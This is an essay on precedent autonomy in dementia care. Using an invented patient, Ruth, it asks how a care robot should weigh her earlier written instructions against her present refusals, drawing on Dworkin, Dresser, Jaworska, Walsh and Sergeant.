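# Earlier Wishes and Present Refusals: How a Care Robot Should Weigh What a Person with Dementia Once Wanted

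## The problem: a person wanted one thing then and wants another now

Precedent autonomy is the claim that decisions a person made while competent should still govern their care after the person can no longer decide. Bioethicists have argued over it since the 1980s, mainly about dementia, because people can live with it for years and some come to refuse help they once asked for, or to enjoy things they once said they would hate. Families and care workers settle these conflicts case by case, but a robot that washes or feeds people acts on whatever its designers decided beforehand, so the designers need an answer too.

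### Dementia and the capacity to decide

Dementia affects memory, thinking and the ability to perform daily activities, and it gets worse over time. Many diseases cause it, and the most common, Alzheimer's disease, contributes to 60–70% of cases. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), 57 million people had the condition in 2021 and nearly 10 million more develop it every year. There is no cure. As dementia advances, people need more help with personal care. They may lose control of their bladder and bowels, have trouble eating, and become aggressive in ways that distress them and those around them. Mood and personality can also change, sometimes before memory does, so a person's wants may change along with her ability to work out how to satisfy them.

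As Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) point out in *That was just your life*, some people with dementia lose their words and others lose most of their memories, so they may need quite different care.

People with dementia also lose the ability to make some decisions before others. Clinicians and lawyers call this ability capacity and judge it one decision at a time. According to the British charity Alzheimer's Society, a person with capacity must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate the decision by any means, including a blink or a squeeze of the hand. BRACE's *When Decisions Become Difficult* gives the example of someone who can choose her clothes or her lunch but struggles with her finances. Assessors may also set a higher standard when a decision carries more risk, a practice that *Designing Consent Processes for Research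 With Older Adults* describes for medical research.

A small German study suggests that early losses are uneven. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 patients and 30 people without dementia about a hypothetical treatment. They scored four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found a significant difference only in understanding, where the patients averaged 5.08 points out of 6 and the others 5.50. Half the patients also saw a brain scan, a diagram and the medicine in its box, which brought no significant improvement. Thirty people per group is too few to conclude that the other three abilities were intact, and the result may not hold at later stages, since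 all the patients came from one practice and had at most mild dementia. The result is consistent with the advice in *10 Principles of Geriatric Psychiatry* that impaired cognition does not by itself establish that a person cannot decide.

According to research gathered in *Discussing physical restrictions in care plan meetings*, people with dementia take part more often in small decisions about daily activities than in large medical ones, and others may exclude them from decisions too early. A care robot that helps with washing, dressing and eating would therefore do much of its work where the person is most likely to still have some say.

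### Directives, and the claim that they still bind

A person who still has capacity can write an advance directive, a document that gives instructions for their care when they can no longer decide. WHO advises people diagnosed with dementia to make a plan of this sort. Some directives only name someone to make the decisions, while others, called living wills, set out what that person should do. A prior wish is broader and includes anything a person said or wrote about future care while still able to decide, even a remark over dinner.

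When no directive fits, someone else has to decide, using one of two standards. Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would have decided. Best interests means deciding by what is good for the person now, although some legal systems count the person's past and present wishes as part of that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox order is to follow the directive if there is one, otherwise to use substituted judgment, and to fall back on best interests when nobody knows enough about the person's earlier values.

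That order suits the conditions for which lawyers first developed it, such as a persistent vegetative state, because an unconscious patient has no new interests to weigh against the old ones. A person with dementia may well have new interests. For example, she may have stopped caring about the intellect she once prized and come to enjoy gardening or music.

Precedent autonomy is a claim about what to do when a person's past and present wishes conflict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, contrasted it with contemporary autonomy, the right to have others respect one's present decisions. He held that people are entitled to shape their lives as a whole, so a decision a person made while competent remains binding even if it contradicts what she wants when it is acted on, provided she did not change her mind while still in charge of her own life. She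 must also have actually made the decision, with the circumstances she is now in in view, so a family's inference from her habits does not qualify, however well founded.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats precedent autonomy as a kind of substituted judgment, in which the surrogate carries out a decision the person actually made instead of reconstructing one they would likely have made. Dworkin's stricter distinction between the two is probably more useful for machines, because software can store a real decision and can just as easily generate a guess about one nobody made. There is no obvious reason to give the guess the same weight as the decision.

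### An invented case: Ruth

Ruth, an invented example, is in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease and still has the capacity to make decisions about her future care. She writes down two instructions: "keep me washed every day, by a machine if need be, even if I complain" and "never give me a toy robot to cuddle". Six years later, she pushes the washing robot's arm away and is happy holding a robot seal.

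Suppose she can no longer follow an explanation of why washing matters. A person with capacity may refuse a wash for any reason or none, so the problem arises once she has lost capacity for this decision. Somebody has to establish that she has lost it.

Ruth agreed to the wash in advance but now objects. She foresaw that she might and told her carers to go ahead regardless, which makes her instruction a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, after the captain who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Following it means that a person or a machine must handle her while she resists. It also requires deciding whether "complain" covers a shove, and whether "if need be" permits using the machine on a morning when a care worker is free. The shove is also ambiguous, since she may be refusing the robot, the cold, the hour, or washing altogether.

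Ruth's earlier instruction rules out the seal, but she is now content with it. Letting her keep it requires no force, whereas following the instruction would hurt her, because someone would have to take away a thing she enjoys. She also did not write "even if I like it". On Dworkin's condition, the washing instruction has a stronger claim to authority, because Ruth anticipated her own protest when she wrote it, while nothing shows that she ever imagined being content with a toy. Although "never" could be read as leaving no exceptions, people write it about things they cannot imagine wanting, so it is some evidence that she had not considered this case.

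An earlier value can also conflict with a new taste, even if the person left no instruction. Suppose Ruth banned toys because she had always hated it when people talked down to her. Even if she had never written the ban, her old dislike of condescension would be in tension with her new liking for something soft in her lap. The questions would then be whether she still holds that value and whether enjoying the seal conflicts with it at all, since she could like fur and still resent baby talk. Most everyday choices fall under no instruction, so a robot that works from a value profile (a stored record of how much a person cares about such things as privacy, health and independence) will encounter this conflict far more often than a direct clash with something the person wrote.

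### Why daily care is a different case

The literature developed around larger choices, which are the subject of most directives. Vulliermet and Kenis begin with the film *Still Alice*, in which a linguistics professor with early-onset Alzheimer's disease records a video telling her future self to take a fatal dose of sleeping pills. When she later finds the video, she seems quite happy, and she never takes the pills because her caregiver arrives and she forgets what she was doing. They then discuss a person who once signed a do-not-resuscitate order and now asks for treatment.

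Washing has lower stakes than resuscitation, and the decision recurs. Doctors act once on an order not to resuscitate, while Ruth's instruction about washing applies every day. The people around her can therefore learn from how she responds. She may push them away at eight o'clock but not at eleven, or mind the spray but not a warm cloth. Letting a patient die gives no such chance to learn. But repetition also compounds the harm of a bad rule, and a carer who overrides Ruth every morning puts her through a daily fight.

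The stakes on any one occasion are usually low. Skipping Tuesday's wash does Ruth little or no harm, though skipping washes for a month might harm her. Forcing one wash on her is also a lesser wrong than letting her die against her pleas. Low stakes weaken arguments on both sides that depend on the outcome being grave, and they let her comfort on the day count for more.

A wash can also be delayed, whereas a decision about resuscitation has to be made within minutes and so forces a choice between the earlier person and the present one. If Ruth shoves a carer away, the carer can leave, come back in half an hour, and may find her holding out her arm. On many mornings this will end the conflict without anyone deciding whose wish governs. But the question returns if a person refuses every offer for three weeks, and meals can be delayed far less than baths.

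Washing, feeding and dressing someone who is awake also requires either her cooperation or some degree of restraint, whereas a patient in a vegetative state does not fight the person who carries out her directive. A philosopher who thinks Ruth's instruction fully binding may still hesitate to restrain her to carry it out.

### What robots can do, and what their software must settle

Robots are only beginning to do this work. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Into My Arms* that AIREC, a humanoid built for care, has lifted a 15 kg mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair without human intervention. But some attempts failed, the shoulder motors are too weak for a 50 kg person, and the team cannot yet guarantee safe movement around a human body. A Shenzhen company has released robots meant to help with toileting, bathing, feeding and dressing, and Chinese care homes are trying out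 similar products, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). Potter, Hawley and colleagues observe in *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* that few assistive robots of any kind have reached everyday use with older people.

When a person refuses care, a human being decides what happens. For everyday matters such as food and clothes, whoever is with the person at the time can judge her capacity, according to Alzheimer's Society's *Assessing the mental capacity of a person with dementia*, and that is usually a relative or a care worker. If refusing personal care could do her significant harm, Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity for Care Providers*, advise care homes in England to formally determine whether she has capacity and, if she lacks it, to investigate her best interests thoroughly, including every way of encouraging her to accept.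 When a washing robot is alone in the room with Ruth, no human being is there to judge her capacity.

One proposal for filling part of that gap is an ethical reasoner, software that compares a robot's possible actions by moral criteria and selects or recommends one. When Ruth pushes the arm away, the robot could carry on, stop, wait twenty minutes and offer again, or call a carer. The software might compare these options by criteria such as her health, distress and autonomy.

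Suppose the software scores each action by adding up its effects on the three criteria, weighted equally, and stopping scores 0. Carrying on with the wash scores +1 for health and −1 for distress, which cancel, so the decision depends on autonomy. If Ruth's autonomous choice is the one she wrote down six years ago, carrying on scores +1 and the robot washes her. If it is the one she is making now with her hand, carrying on scores −1 and the robot stops. The numbers are invented and a real system would be more elaborate. But even with more criteria or finer weights, the programmer would still have to decide which sign to enter for autonomy, and an instruction to "respect autonomy" is consistent with either.

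A robot without the reasoner still favours one wish over the other. It always puts the present refusal first if it stops whenever it meets resistance, and the earlier instruction first if it runs its washing programme to the end. Waiting and offering again is sensible, but someone must still decide how many refusals, over how many days, should lead the robot to call a person, and what that person should then do with the sentence Ruth wrote.

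## The case for letting earlier wishes govern

The best-known argument for doing what Ruth wrote comes from Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993), and it has four steps. Autonomy matters because it protects a person's capacity to shape her life by her own convictions. The interests that grow out of those convictions outlast her ability to remember them. Someone who has lost that capacity forms no new interests of this kind, only interests in how her days feel. So when her earlier decision conflicts with what she wants now, the earlier decision governs.

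### What autonomy protects

Most people accept that competent adults should be allowed to make bad choices, but they can disagree about why. One explanation, which Dworkin called the evidentiary view and rejected, is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. He noted that this view gives advance directives little weight, because the people who write them are guessing about circumstances they have never been in. He objected that others have to respect some choices even when the people making them don't believe they are choosing what is best for themselves. Smokers may go on smoking while agreeing that it is bad for them, and a patient may turn down treatment she needs so that somebody else can have it.

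Dworkin preferred the integrity view, on which autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping her life according to her own character and convictions. He wrote that autonomy allows us "to lead our own lives rather than being led along them". A living will is a clear exercise of autonomy in this sense, because the person writing it is deciding what sort of life she will have led.

Dworkin was concerned with a general capacity to see particular decisions as parts of a whole life, whereas clinicians judge capacity one decision at a time. A person with mild dementia still has this general capacity if her choices are fairly stable and fit the way she lived before, but she has lost it if they systematically contradict one another. A patient who is occasionally lucid but wants something different each time does not regain it on her good days, because it is the capacity to give structure to a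 continuing life.

Dworkin argued that autonomy covers more than present decisions, using the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, his doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But suppose the accident that makes him need blood has also deranged him, and that he will recover and be appalled to learn he was given it. Dworkin thought that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it. The cases differ because the deranged man lacks the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. Future regret does not explain the difference, since the doctors should give blood to the sane man even if they are confident he will regret it tomorrow. Someone with advanced dementia also lacks the capacity to cancel an earlier decision.

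The comparison is not quite fair to the person with dementia. The Witness will recover and have to live with the transfusion, while a person with dementia will never recover and be appalled at what was done. Dworkin counted the recovery only as confirmation that the man had not changed his mind beforehand, but it seems to matter in its own right.

### Interests that outlast memory

*Life's Dominion* distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels from the inside, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, and they end when the person no longer enjoys the experience. There is no point, for example, in serving someone's past interest in playing with dolls if she can no longer enjoy it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Critical interests concern whether one's life goes well by one's own convictions about what makes it good, and satisfying them matters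 even if nobody feels it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has an interest in its preservation, and it makes sense for others to look after it for his sake after he dies.

Dworkin held that a person's critical interests remain her most important ones even when she can no longer take an interest in them. He also held that people with serious dementia have only experiential interests of their own. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes this, arguing that many of them still value things and do not merely enjoy them. If Dworkin was right on both points, nothing a person with serious dementia wants now can outrank what she decided earlier.

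Dworkin tested the argument on a hard case. In 1991 Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease he had got to know. As Sergeant (2024) retells it in *The problem of value change*, she listened to the same songs over and over and did not remember her carers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, years before her illness, had said she would not want anyone to prolong her life if she developed dementia, and that she now needs treatment for something curable.

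Dworkin concluded that Margo's carers should follow her directive and let her die. According to Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, Dworkin thought this would respect her autonomy and serve her best interests, however contented she was. He had admitted in 1986 that his view had "austere consequences", and he allowed that carers might be unable to refuse a patient who pleads to live, or might have other good reasons to treat her. But he insisted that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

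The claim about Margo's best interests is the weaker half of his conclusion. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, discusses a similar patient, Rupina, and argues that receiving antibiotics is best for her. Hawkins holds that an action is never beneficent merely because it would improve someone's life as a whole. According to Byers, she thinks something is good for a person only if it improves the person's experience or the person values it at the time. By this standard, dying of a curable illness is not good for Margo, because it would not improve her experience and she does not value it.

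Byers adds that a period of dementia does not spoil the life before it. Discovering that one's partner had always led a double life would change the value of the shared years, but dementia reveals nothing like that about the past. A defender of Dworkin can drop the claim about best interests and keep the one about autonomy, since the smokers example shows that others may have to respect a choice that is bad for the chooser. The defender must then accept that Margo's carers should let her die even though dying does her no good.

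The legal scholar Norman Cantor would accept something like that in his own case. Living with dementia, happily or not, conflicts with his "personal vision of dignity", and he cares a great deal about how people will remember him. He goes further than Dworkin. The middle stage of dementia can last a long time without an infection that doctors could leave untreated, so Cantor wants people to be able to direct carers to stop offering them food and water at a stage they have chosen, while giving sedation and pain relief. But he accepts a duty not to cause pain or distress to the person he may become. Cantor explains well why someone might care now about a time when she will have stopped caring, just as people care about their reputations after death. It is less clear that a contented old age with dementia would damage the memories of those who loved him.

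Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave a less demanding defence in *Deciding for Others*. Letting people decide for themselves usually promotes their well-being, and the decisions a person made while competent also gave her life its shape and meaning, so others should go on respecting them unless she renounced them. This defence does not depend on ranking her convictions above everything she now enjoys, so it gives carers less reason to follow a directive that has plainly stopped doing her any good.

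### Forgetting a preference and giving it up

On any of these accounts, a decision loses its authority if the person who made it changed her mind while she was still able to. Carers therefore need to tell a change of mind from a lapse of memory. The philosopher John Davis analysed the difference. In *Beyond competence*, Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015) use his work to defend directives about taking part in medical research. They argue that dementia takes away a person's ability to reaffirm a preference, and that losing this ability is not the same as renouncing the preference. On this analysis, Ruth has changed her mind about washing if she reconsidered her earlier view and came to a different conclusion, but not if she merely forgot it.

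Time alone does not cancel a decision. The legal scholar Nancy Rhoden argued that a delay between making a choice and acting on it does not change the choice's authority, and Jongsma and van de Vathorst point out that a person's marriage and mortgage remain valid after dementia sets in. They also cite a Jehovah's Witness whose refusal of blood still stands while he is unconscious during surgery. But his case is easier than that of a patient who is awake and wants the treatment, because the unconscious man is not asking for anything.

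Davis would have carers judge whether an old preference still applies by imagining what the patient would prefer in her present situation if she were competent. Their answer can only be an estimate, and Dworkin refused to base precedent autonomy on estimates of what a person would have wanted. The test is easier to defend as a check on a decision she actually made, since carers would then be asking whether that decision covers her present situation rather than making a new one for her.

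Jongsma has since sharpened the distinction by contrasting losing a value with choosing to drop it. An athlete who loses the ability to run in an accident may decide to care about other things. A person with dementia does not choose what she forgets. Jongsma therefore argues that the values such a person still expresses should not take priority over the ones she held before.

Sergeant objects that people do not choose most of their values anyway, since they get them from parents, schooling and chance. He imagines Carl, who watched his grandmother's dementia progress until she no longer knew him. Carl told his doctor he wanted no life-extending care if he reached that stage. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of the instruction, Carl says that recognising his family no longer seems relevant. He did not choose to forget, but the doctor should clearly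 follow what he says now.

The example shows that a change can count even if the person didn't choose it. But unlike Margo, Carl can hear his old instruction, understand it and reject it. To extend the point to her, Sergeant must also claim that people who cannot do this may still value things in the relevant sense, which Dworkin and Jongsma deny.

### Dresser's objection: the patient who exists now

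In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), the American law professor Rebecca Dresser attacked the legal rule that past preferences come first. She argued that people judge what makes life worth living by their current abilities and activities. When those change, a competent person can revise her decisions, but a patient without capacity cannot. Such a patient no longer values having once exercised self-determination, so she gains nothing when others follow her earlier wishes, and she may suffer as a result. Dresser wanted decisions to rest on the patient's present interests.

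Her objection covers both patients who earlier refused treatment that would now benefit them and patients who asked for all available treatment but now find it a burden. The second is roughly Ruth's position with the washing robot. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, her direct reply to Dworkin, Dresser (1995) drew the fairly modest conclusion that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death.

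Dworkin answers with the example of the sailor's boat. If it makes sense to preserve the boat for the dead sailor's sake, serving a past interest is not pointless. But nobody suffers when his friends varnish the boat, whereas Margo stands to lose her life. The example shows that past interests can count for something, but not that they outweigh present ones. For that, Dworkin has to rely on his claim that critical interests are always a person's most important.

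Dresser also doubted that directives are properly informed. People writing them cannot foresee every illness or know about later treatments, and they usually lack the continuing discussion with family and doctors that helps competent patients decide. They have also never experienced the condition they are writing about. Jongsma and van de Vathorst reply that a man's decision to get a tattoo is valid even though he cannot know whether he will like it at 65. They require sufficient rather than complete information, and accept that a directive based on false information has less authority. That concession matters because healthy people may misjudge what living with dementia is like. The tattoo comparison is also limited, because a man who regrets his tattoo at 65 can still decide what to do about it, which a person with dementia may no longer be able to do with a directive.

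Another worry is that people will invoke a patient's past preferences to justify what they want themselves. Dresser describes *In re Spring*, a 1980 Massachusetts case about a conscious but senile 78-year-old man who needed dialysis. He sometimes physically resisted it, and staff had to sedate him heavily. The court allowed his doctors to stop the treatment, relying on his wife's and son's belief that he would have wanted this. Yet he had accepted dialysis some months earlier, while apparently competent, and nurses had reportedly heard him say that he wanted to live.

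Dworkin's theory does not support that ruling, because Spring had made no decision for anyone to follow. Rhoden was also more cautious where there was no clear earlier choice. According to Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, Rhoden would normally let a family refuse treatment, but not if the patient could still experience some of life's pleasures and pain or limitations did not outweigh them. Defenders of earlier wishes can therefore answer the worry about misuse by requiring a real decision, but their view then gives no guidance for the many patients who never made one.

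### Whether the author and the patient are the same person

Dresser also made a more radical argument, which she took from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit held that a person's identity over time depends on connections between her memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and that these connections can be stronger or weaker. If almost none remain, the woman who wrote the directive and the woman in the care home may be different people. The writer would then have no more right than a stranger to decide what happens to the patient.

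Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. Other philosophers have tried to explain why it survives. In Rhoden's view, a person's identity includes her life history and relationships, which continue when her memory fails. David DeGrazia argues that we are human animals, so a woman with dementia remains the same individual as long as her body stays alive.

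Buchanan allowed that psychological connections matter to identity, but he thought a person survives as long as enough of them remain, and he set that threshold low. Ruth can forget a great deal and still be Ruth. He thought that anyone who falls below the threshold has also lost the capacities that make a being a person. Buchanan and Brock then gave the earlier person "something like a property right" over what remains, comparable to the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls extending such a right to conscious beings controversial, with good reason, because a conscious being can be frightened and a corpse cannot. The low threshold is the more useful part of the reply, because it is hard to believe that Margo, who paints and enjoys company, has fallen below it.

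Another reply is that an interest can outlive its owner, as the sailor's interest in a boat does. This reply is weaker than it seems, because if the patient really were somebody else, the woman who wrote the earlier wishes would have an interest in what happens to another living woman. Caring how other people live does not give anyone authority over them.

Jeff McMahan thinks the same individual survives dementia, but a person has less reason for self-interested concern about a future self as the psychological ties between them weaken. He still sides with the earlier self in cases like Margo's, because the earlier self's interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. That seems a fair reason to give them weight. But if the ties are as weak as McMahan supposes, it is hard to see why the earlier self should be so concerned about a few contented years at the end.

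The identity objection is probably less damaging than Dresser's simpler objection that present interests should come first, which does not depend on Ruth having become a different person.

### Binding oneself against a foreseen change

A self-binding directive, like Ruth's about washing, has to stay in force even when its author later objects. Writers on mental health care have proposed such directives for psychiatric patients, and some legal systems now give them statutory force.

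Parfit's story of a nineteenth-century Russian, which Dresser recounts, shows the reasoning clearly. A young socialist will inherit large estates in several years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

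The young man foresaw the particular change that might make him object and disowned it in advance, and an ordinary promise requires neither. If he had not foreseen the change, his wish about the land would not have covered what should happen if he later wanted the opposite. If he had foreseen it but not disowned it, his wife could reasonably think that he would want her to listen to the older man. Dworkin's argument also requires that the later objector has lost the general capacity to direct his life. Otherwise his objection is a change of mind, like that of the sane Witness who asks for blood. The Russian in middle age would not meet this requirement, since growing more conservative is not a loss of capacity.

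He also overstates his case by telling his wife that he will have ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Parfit thought that she might then feel bound to refuse, since the man before her could not release her from a promise made to someone else. Dresser asks why she should keep a promise to a man who no longer exists at the expense of the husband who does. The argument for self-binding is stronger without that claim. A person writing a directive about dementia should accept that the patient will still be her, and still ask others to follow her earlier judgment. She can reject the patient's later wish while recognizing the patient's distress as her own.

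### Ruth's two instructions

Suppose Ruth had also written that nobody should treat her for pneumonia once she no longer recognises her family. Dworkin's argument fits this refusal well, because the refusal concerns how her life ends, and people have convictions about that. It also extends her existing right to refuse treatment into the future, and her carers can comply by not treating her.

The washing instruction is a request for care, not a refusal. While Ruth was competent, she could stop anyone from washing her, but she could not oblige a carer to hold her down and wash her while she struggled. Precedent autonomy by itself only preserves the rights she had then, so it is hard to see how it could give her a stronger claim on her carers after she has lost capacity.

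Ruth did not record the reason for her instruction, so it is also unclear whether it expresses a critical interest. If she liked feeling clean, her interest was experiential and ended when she stopped liking it. If she could not bear the thought of people seeing her dirty, her interest was closer to Cantor's concern with how others will remember him. Even then, a warm cloth or a wash every other day might serve her conviction as well as the machine does, whereas there is only one way to comply with a refusal of antibiotics.

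Ruth's incapacity may also be too narrow for Dworkin's argument. She has lost the capacity to decide about washing, but she may still have the general capacity he had in mind. If her choices are still fairly stable and in character, her shove may count as a change of mind. There could be a long period when clinicians find Ruth unable to decide about washing but Dworkin's argument still does not put her old instruction first.

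The words "even if I complain" are the strongest point in the instruction's favour. But Ruth may have been picturing someone who grumbles because she has forgotten why she needs a wash. If the woman in the bathroom is terrified of the machine, or has a sore shoulder, her objection is not the kind Ruth dismissed in advance. Carers can also withhold antibiotics while keeping a patient comfortable, but a forced wash is distressing by its nature. Even Cantor accepts a duty to spare his later self distress. The instruction gives Ruth's carers a good reason to keep offering washes and to look for a kind she will accept, but a much weaker reason to force one on her.

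With the seal, a lot depends on whether Ruth's ban expressed a taste or a conviction. If she merely found such toys silly, her dislike lapsed when she came to enjoy one. If she believed that a grown woman with a toy in her lap has lost her dignity, Dworkin would say that she still has this critical interest, although she has forgotten it. Davis's test does not settle this, because a lucid Ruth who saw herself with the seal might be mortified or glad that she looked so calm.

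If Ruth had added "however happy it makes me", so that the ban clearly covered her present contentment, Dworkin's reasoning about Margo would seem to require Ruth's carers to take the seal away. A defender could answer that a toy is too minor to affect the shape of a life, so no critical interest is at stake. That is plausible, but the same could be said of what Ruth eats for lunch, which jumper she wears and whether she has her bath on Tuesday. The argument would then offer little guidance on most of the care a robot might give her.

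## The case for the person as he or she is now

Dworkin's argument depends on the premise that people with serious dementia can enjoy things and suffer but no longer have convictions of their own. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) accepted much of his reasoning but rejected this premise. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease still have critical interests and keep the part of autonomy that matters most. If she is right, a present wish that conflicts with an earlier one may also express a conviction.

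### Valuing without planning a life

Dworkin described autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character or conviction. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska points out that this combines the ability to value, which means having convictions at all, with the ability to act on those convictions in real circumstances. Dementia often damages the second ability first. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family and believe in helping others, but her short-term memory fails too quickly for her to work out how to act on either.

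Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from only desiring it. A person can have a desire without thinking well of it, like a smoker who would be glad to lose the craving. Someone who values a thing thinks she is right to care about it and would be making a mistake if she stopped. Her self-respect also depends on living up to that value, so she feels ashamed when she falls short. And she thinks the thing matters even if she won't experience the result, as parents want their children to do well after the parents have died. None of this requires her to see her life as a whole, so a woman who can't remember where she went to school can still be ashamed of having been rude at breakfast.

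One of Jaworska's examples, which Sergeant retells, is a patient who did not know what day it was, retained nothing new and got lost on the way to the toilet. She still volunteered for a research study because she thought she should "help her fellow man". This was a judgement about what she ought to do, not just a wish to take part. But she could hardly have found a study by herself or turned up on the right day. On Jaworska's account, a surrogate's job is to start from what the person still values and do the planning she can't do. As long as she can value things, her present values have authority over her care, and the surrogate may set aside earlier values that conflict with them.

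Jongsma and colleagues reply that people with dementia have passing wishes rather than values, because values must develop over time through reflection and adjustment. Sergeant answers with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's less demanding account, on which a person values something if she believes it is valuable, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and has emotions about it that she thinks are appropriate. Sergeant thinks many people with dementia meet this standard, and that even Margo does, because she regularly seeks out the things she enjoys. But that doesn't seem enough to show that she values them, since people regularly seek out plenty of things merely because they like them. The research volunteer is therefore the better example.

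In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins accepts that people like Rupina, one of her examples, can still value things, but notes that this alone does not defeat the earlier wish. The conflict is then between two convictions rather than between a conviction and a pleasure, and someone could still argue that the earlier conviction wins. Jaworska's best answer is that a competent person's current values ordinarily replace her old ones. If current values have this authority because the person is able to value, they should keep it when she can still value but can no longer plan.

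### What Ruth's shove might mean

Ruth pushes the robot's arm away without explaining herself. Vulliermet and Kenis, drawing on work by Spencer, argue that carers should treat such gestures as a kind of testimony. People readily find meaning in one another's faces and movements, but they often stop when someone has late-stage dementia. Some carers decide in advance that there is nothing to understand, and others pay attention but dismiss the gestures as confusion. But a carer who expects to find a conviction may read one into a flinch.

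Carers can test their explanations of why Ruth pushes by changing the circumstances. If she is cold, she should stop pushing once the bathroom is warm. If her shoulder hurts, she will probably also wince when somebody helps her into a cardigan. If she is afraid of the machine, she may tense up when its motor starts, before anyone has undressed her. If the reason is modesty, she might pull the towel back over herself, accept help with her face and hands but nothing else, and relax when the door is shut.

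A regular pattern does not by itself show that Ruth values modesty, because a fear of water can be just as regular. Jaworska's criteria point to better evidence. Ruth might look embarrassed rather than alarmed, or cover herself when a stranger walks in, even though she is warm and nobody intends to wash her. She might hurry to shut the door on a neighbour who is undressing, which would suggest she thinks people ought to have privacy and does not merely dislike a sensation. If she can still talk, saying "it isn't decent" would be stronger evidence that she values modesty than saying "no".

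If Ruth does value modesty, her carers can help her act on it by leaving the towel in place or handing her the cloth. They might even keep using the robot but leave the room themselves, since a modest person may prefer a machine to being seen by another person. That could be why she wrote "by a machine if need be".

Her present values could also be a reason to wash her. On Jaworska's account, respecting the present person does not mean obeying every gesture. Suppose she is mortified when her daughter notices that she smells, but cannot connect the smell with the arm coming to wash her. A carer who gently talks her round would be helping her to act on something she cares about now.

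A person's shove still matters when it comes from fear or pain. Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, argues that an important part of autonomy is the ability to control one's own experience through choice, and that anyone who can still make choices has a claim to this. Soofi (2022), in *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, uses Shiffrin's example of terminally ill children, who will never become competent adults but whose preferences most people think deserve respect. Defenders of earlier wishes can accept this and still insist that acting on a conviction matters much more than getting one's way.

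The cause of the shove matters mostly for what the carers should do next. If Ruth was cold, a heater removes the conflict. If she was defending her modesty, they have to weigh that conviction against the one in her written instruction, assuming the instruction expressed a conviction at all.

### Dementia as a transformation

Emily Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020) begins with a real patient she calls Mrs Black, who had mid-stage dementia at 85. Mrs Black could not recall her relatives' names or faces, but she took great pleasure in her days, and her nurses described her as exceptionally happy. When she developed a serious bacterial infection, the people deciding for her followed her advance directive, which led to her death. Walsh thinks they were wrong.

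Walsh's argument uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience. Such an experience is unlike anything the person has known, so she cannot properly imagine it beforehand, and it changes what she cares about. Having a first child is a standard example. Walsh argues that dementia can also be transformative, because it alters a person's mental abilities so deeply that she experiences her relationships and daily life differently, and her preferences change as a result. People accept the new preferences of someone who has become a parent, so Walsh thinks they should also give weight to those of someone who has developed dementia.

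She also doubts that critical interests always outrank experiential ones. The ranking seems obvious when close relationships are compared with eating chocolate cake, but much less so when the experience is acute pain. The same doubt applies to washing, because Ruth's interest in not being frightened every morning is experiential but more serious than an interest in eating cake.

*Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (2020), a reply published the same year, disputes Walsh's interpretations of Dworkin and Paul and her claims about the ethics and legality of clinical practice. Walsh observed that clinicians tend to favour what patients want after the onset of dementia. This is some evidence of what experienced clinicians can bear to do, but it does not show that they are right.

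A more basic difficulty is that transformation explains why a preference changed without showing that the new one should be followed. Someone might refuse to join a cult although she is sure she would love it once inside, and might ask her friends to get her out if she ever joined. Her later devotion would not prove her wrong, because the cult produced it. Walsh's defenders can answer that her friends could return her to her earlier life, whereas nobody can bring Ruth back from dementia. Ruth has to live with her carers' decisions as the person she has become.

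By "value change", Sergeant means any change in a person's overall set of values, including a change in their relative importance. A person who loses one value through forgetting may give more weight to those that remain. This makes his claim easier to believe, since it doesn't depend on people with advanced dementia forming new ideals.

Sergeant illustrates this with a second version of his story about Carl, who had refused in advance any life-extending care once he no longer recognised his family. In this version, Carl develops Alzheimer's instead of being in a car crash. He forgets his grandmother's illness and spends his days chatting with other patients, listening to birds and reading the newspaper. He says that things are simpler now but that he has learned to enjoy what he has left. Doctors may find him unable to decide about his treatment, but Sergeant thinks Carl plainly still values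 his life.

Sergeant adds that autonomy fades gradually, while a capacity assessment sets a cutoff that is often arbitrary. He would therefore ask a substitute decision-maker to judge what the person would choose now if she could decide, not what she would have chosen before the illness. If dementia is so advanced that nobody can tell what she values any longer, he would let a directive guide her care only where it agrees with her present interests.

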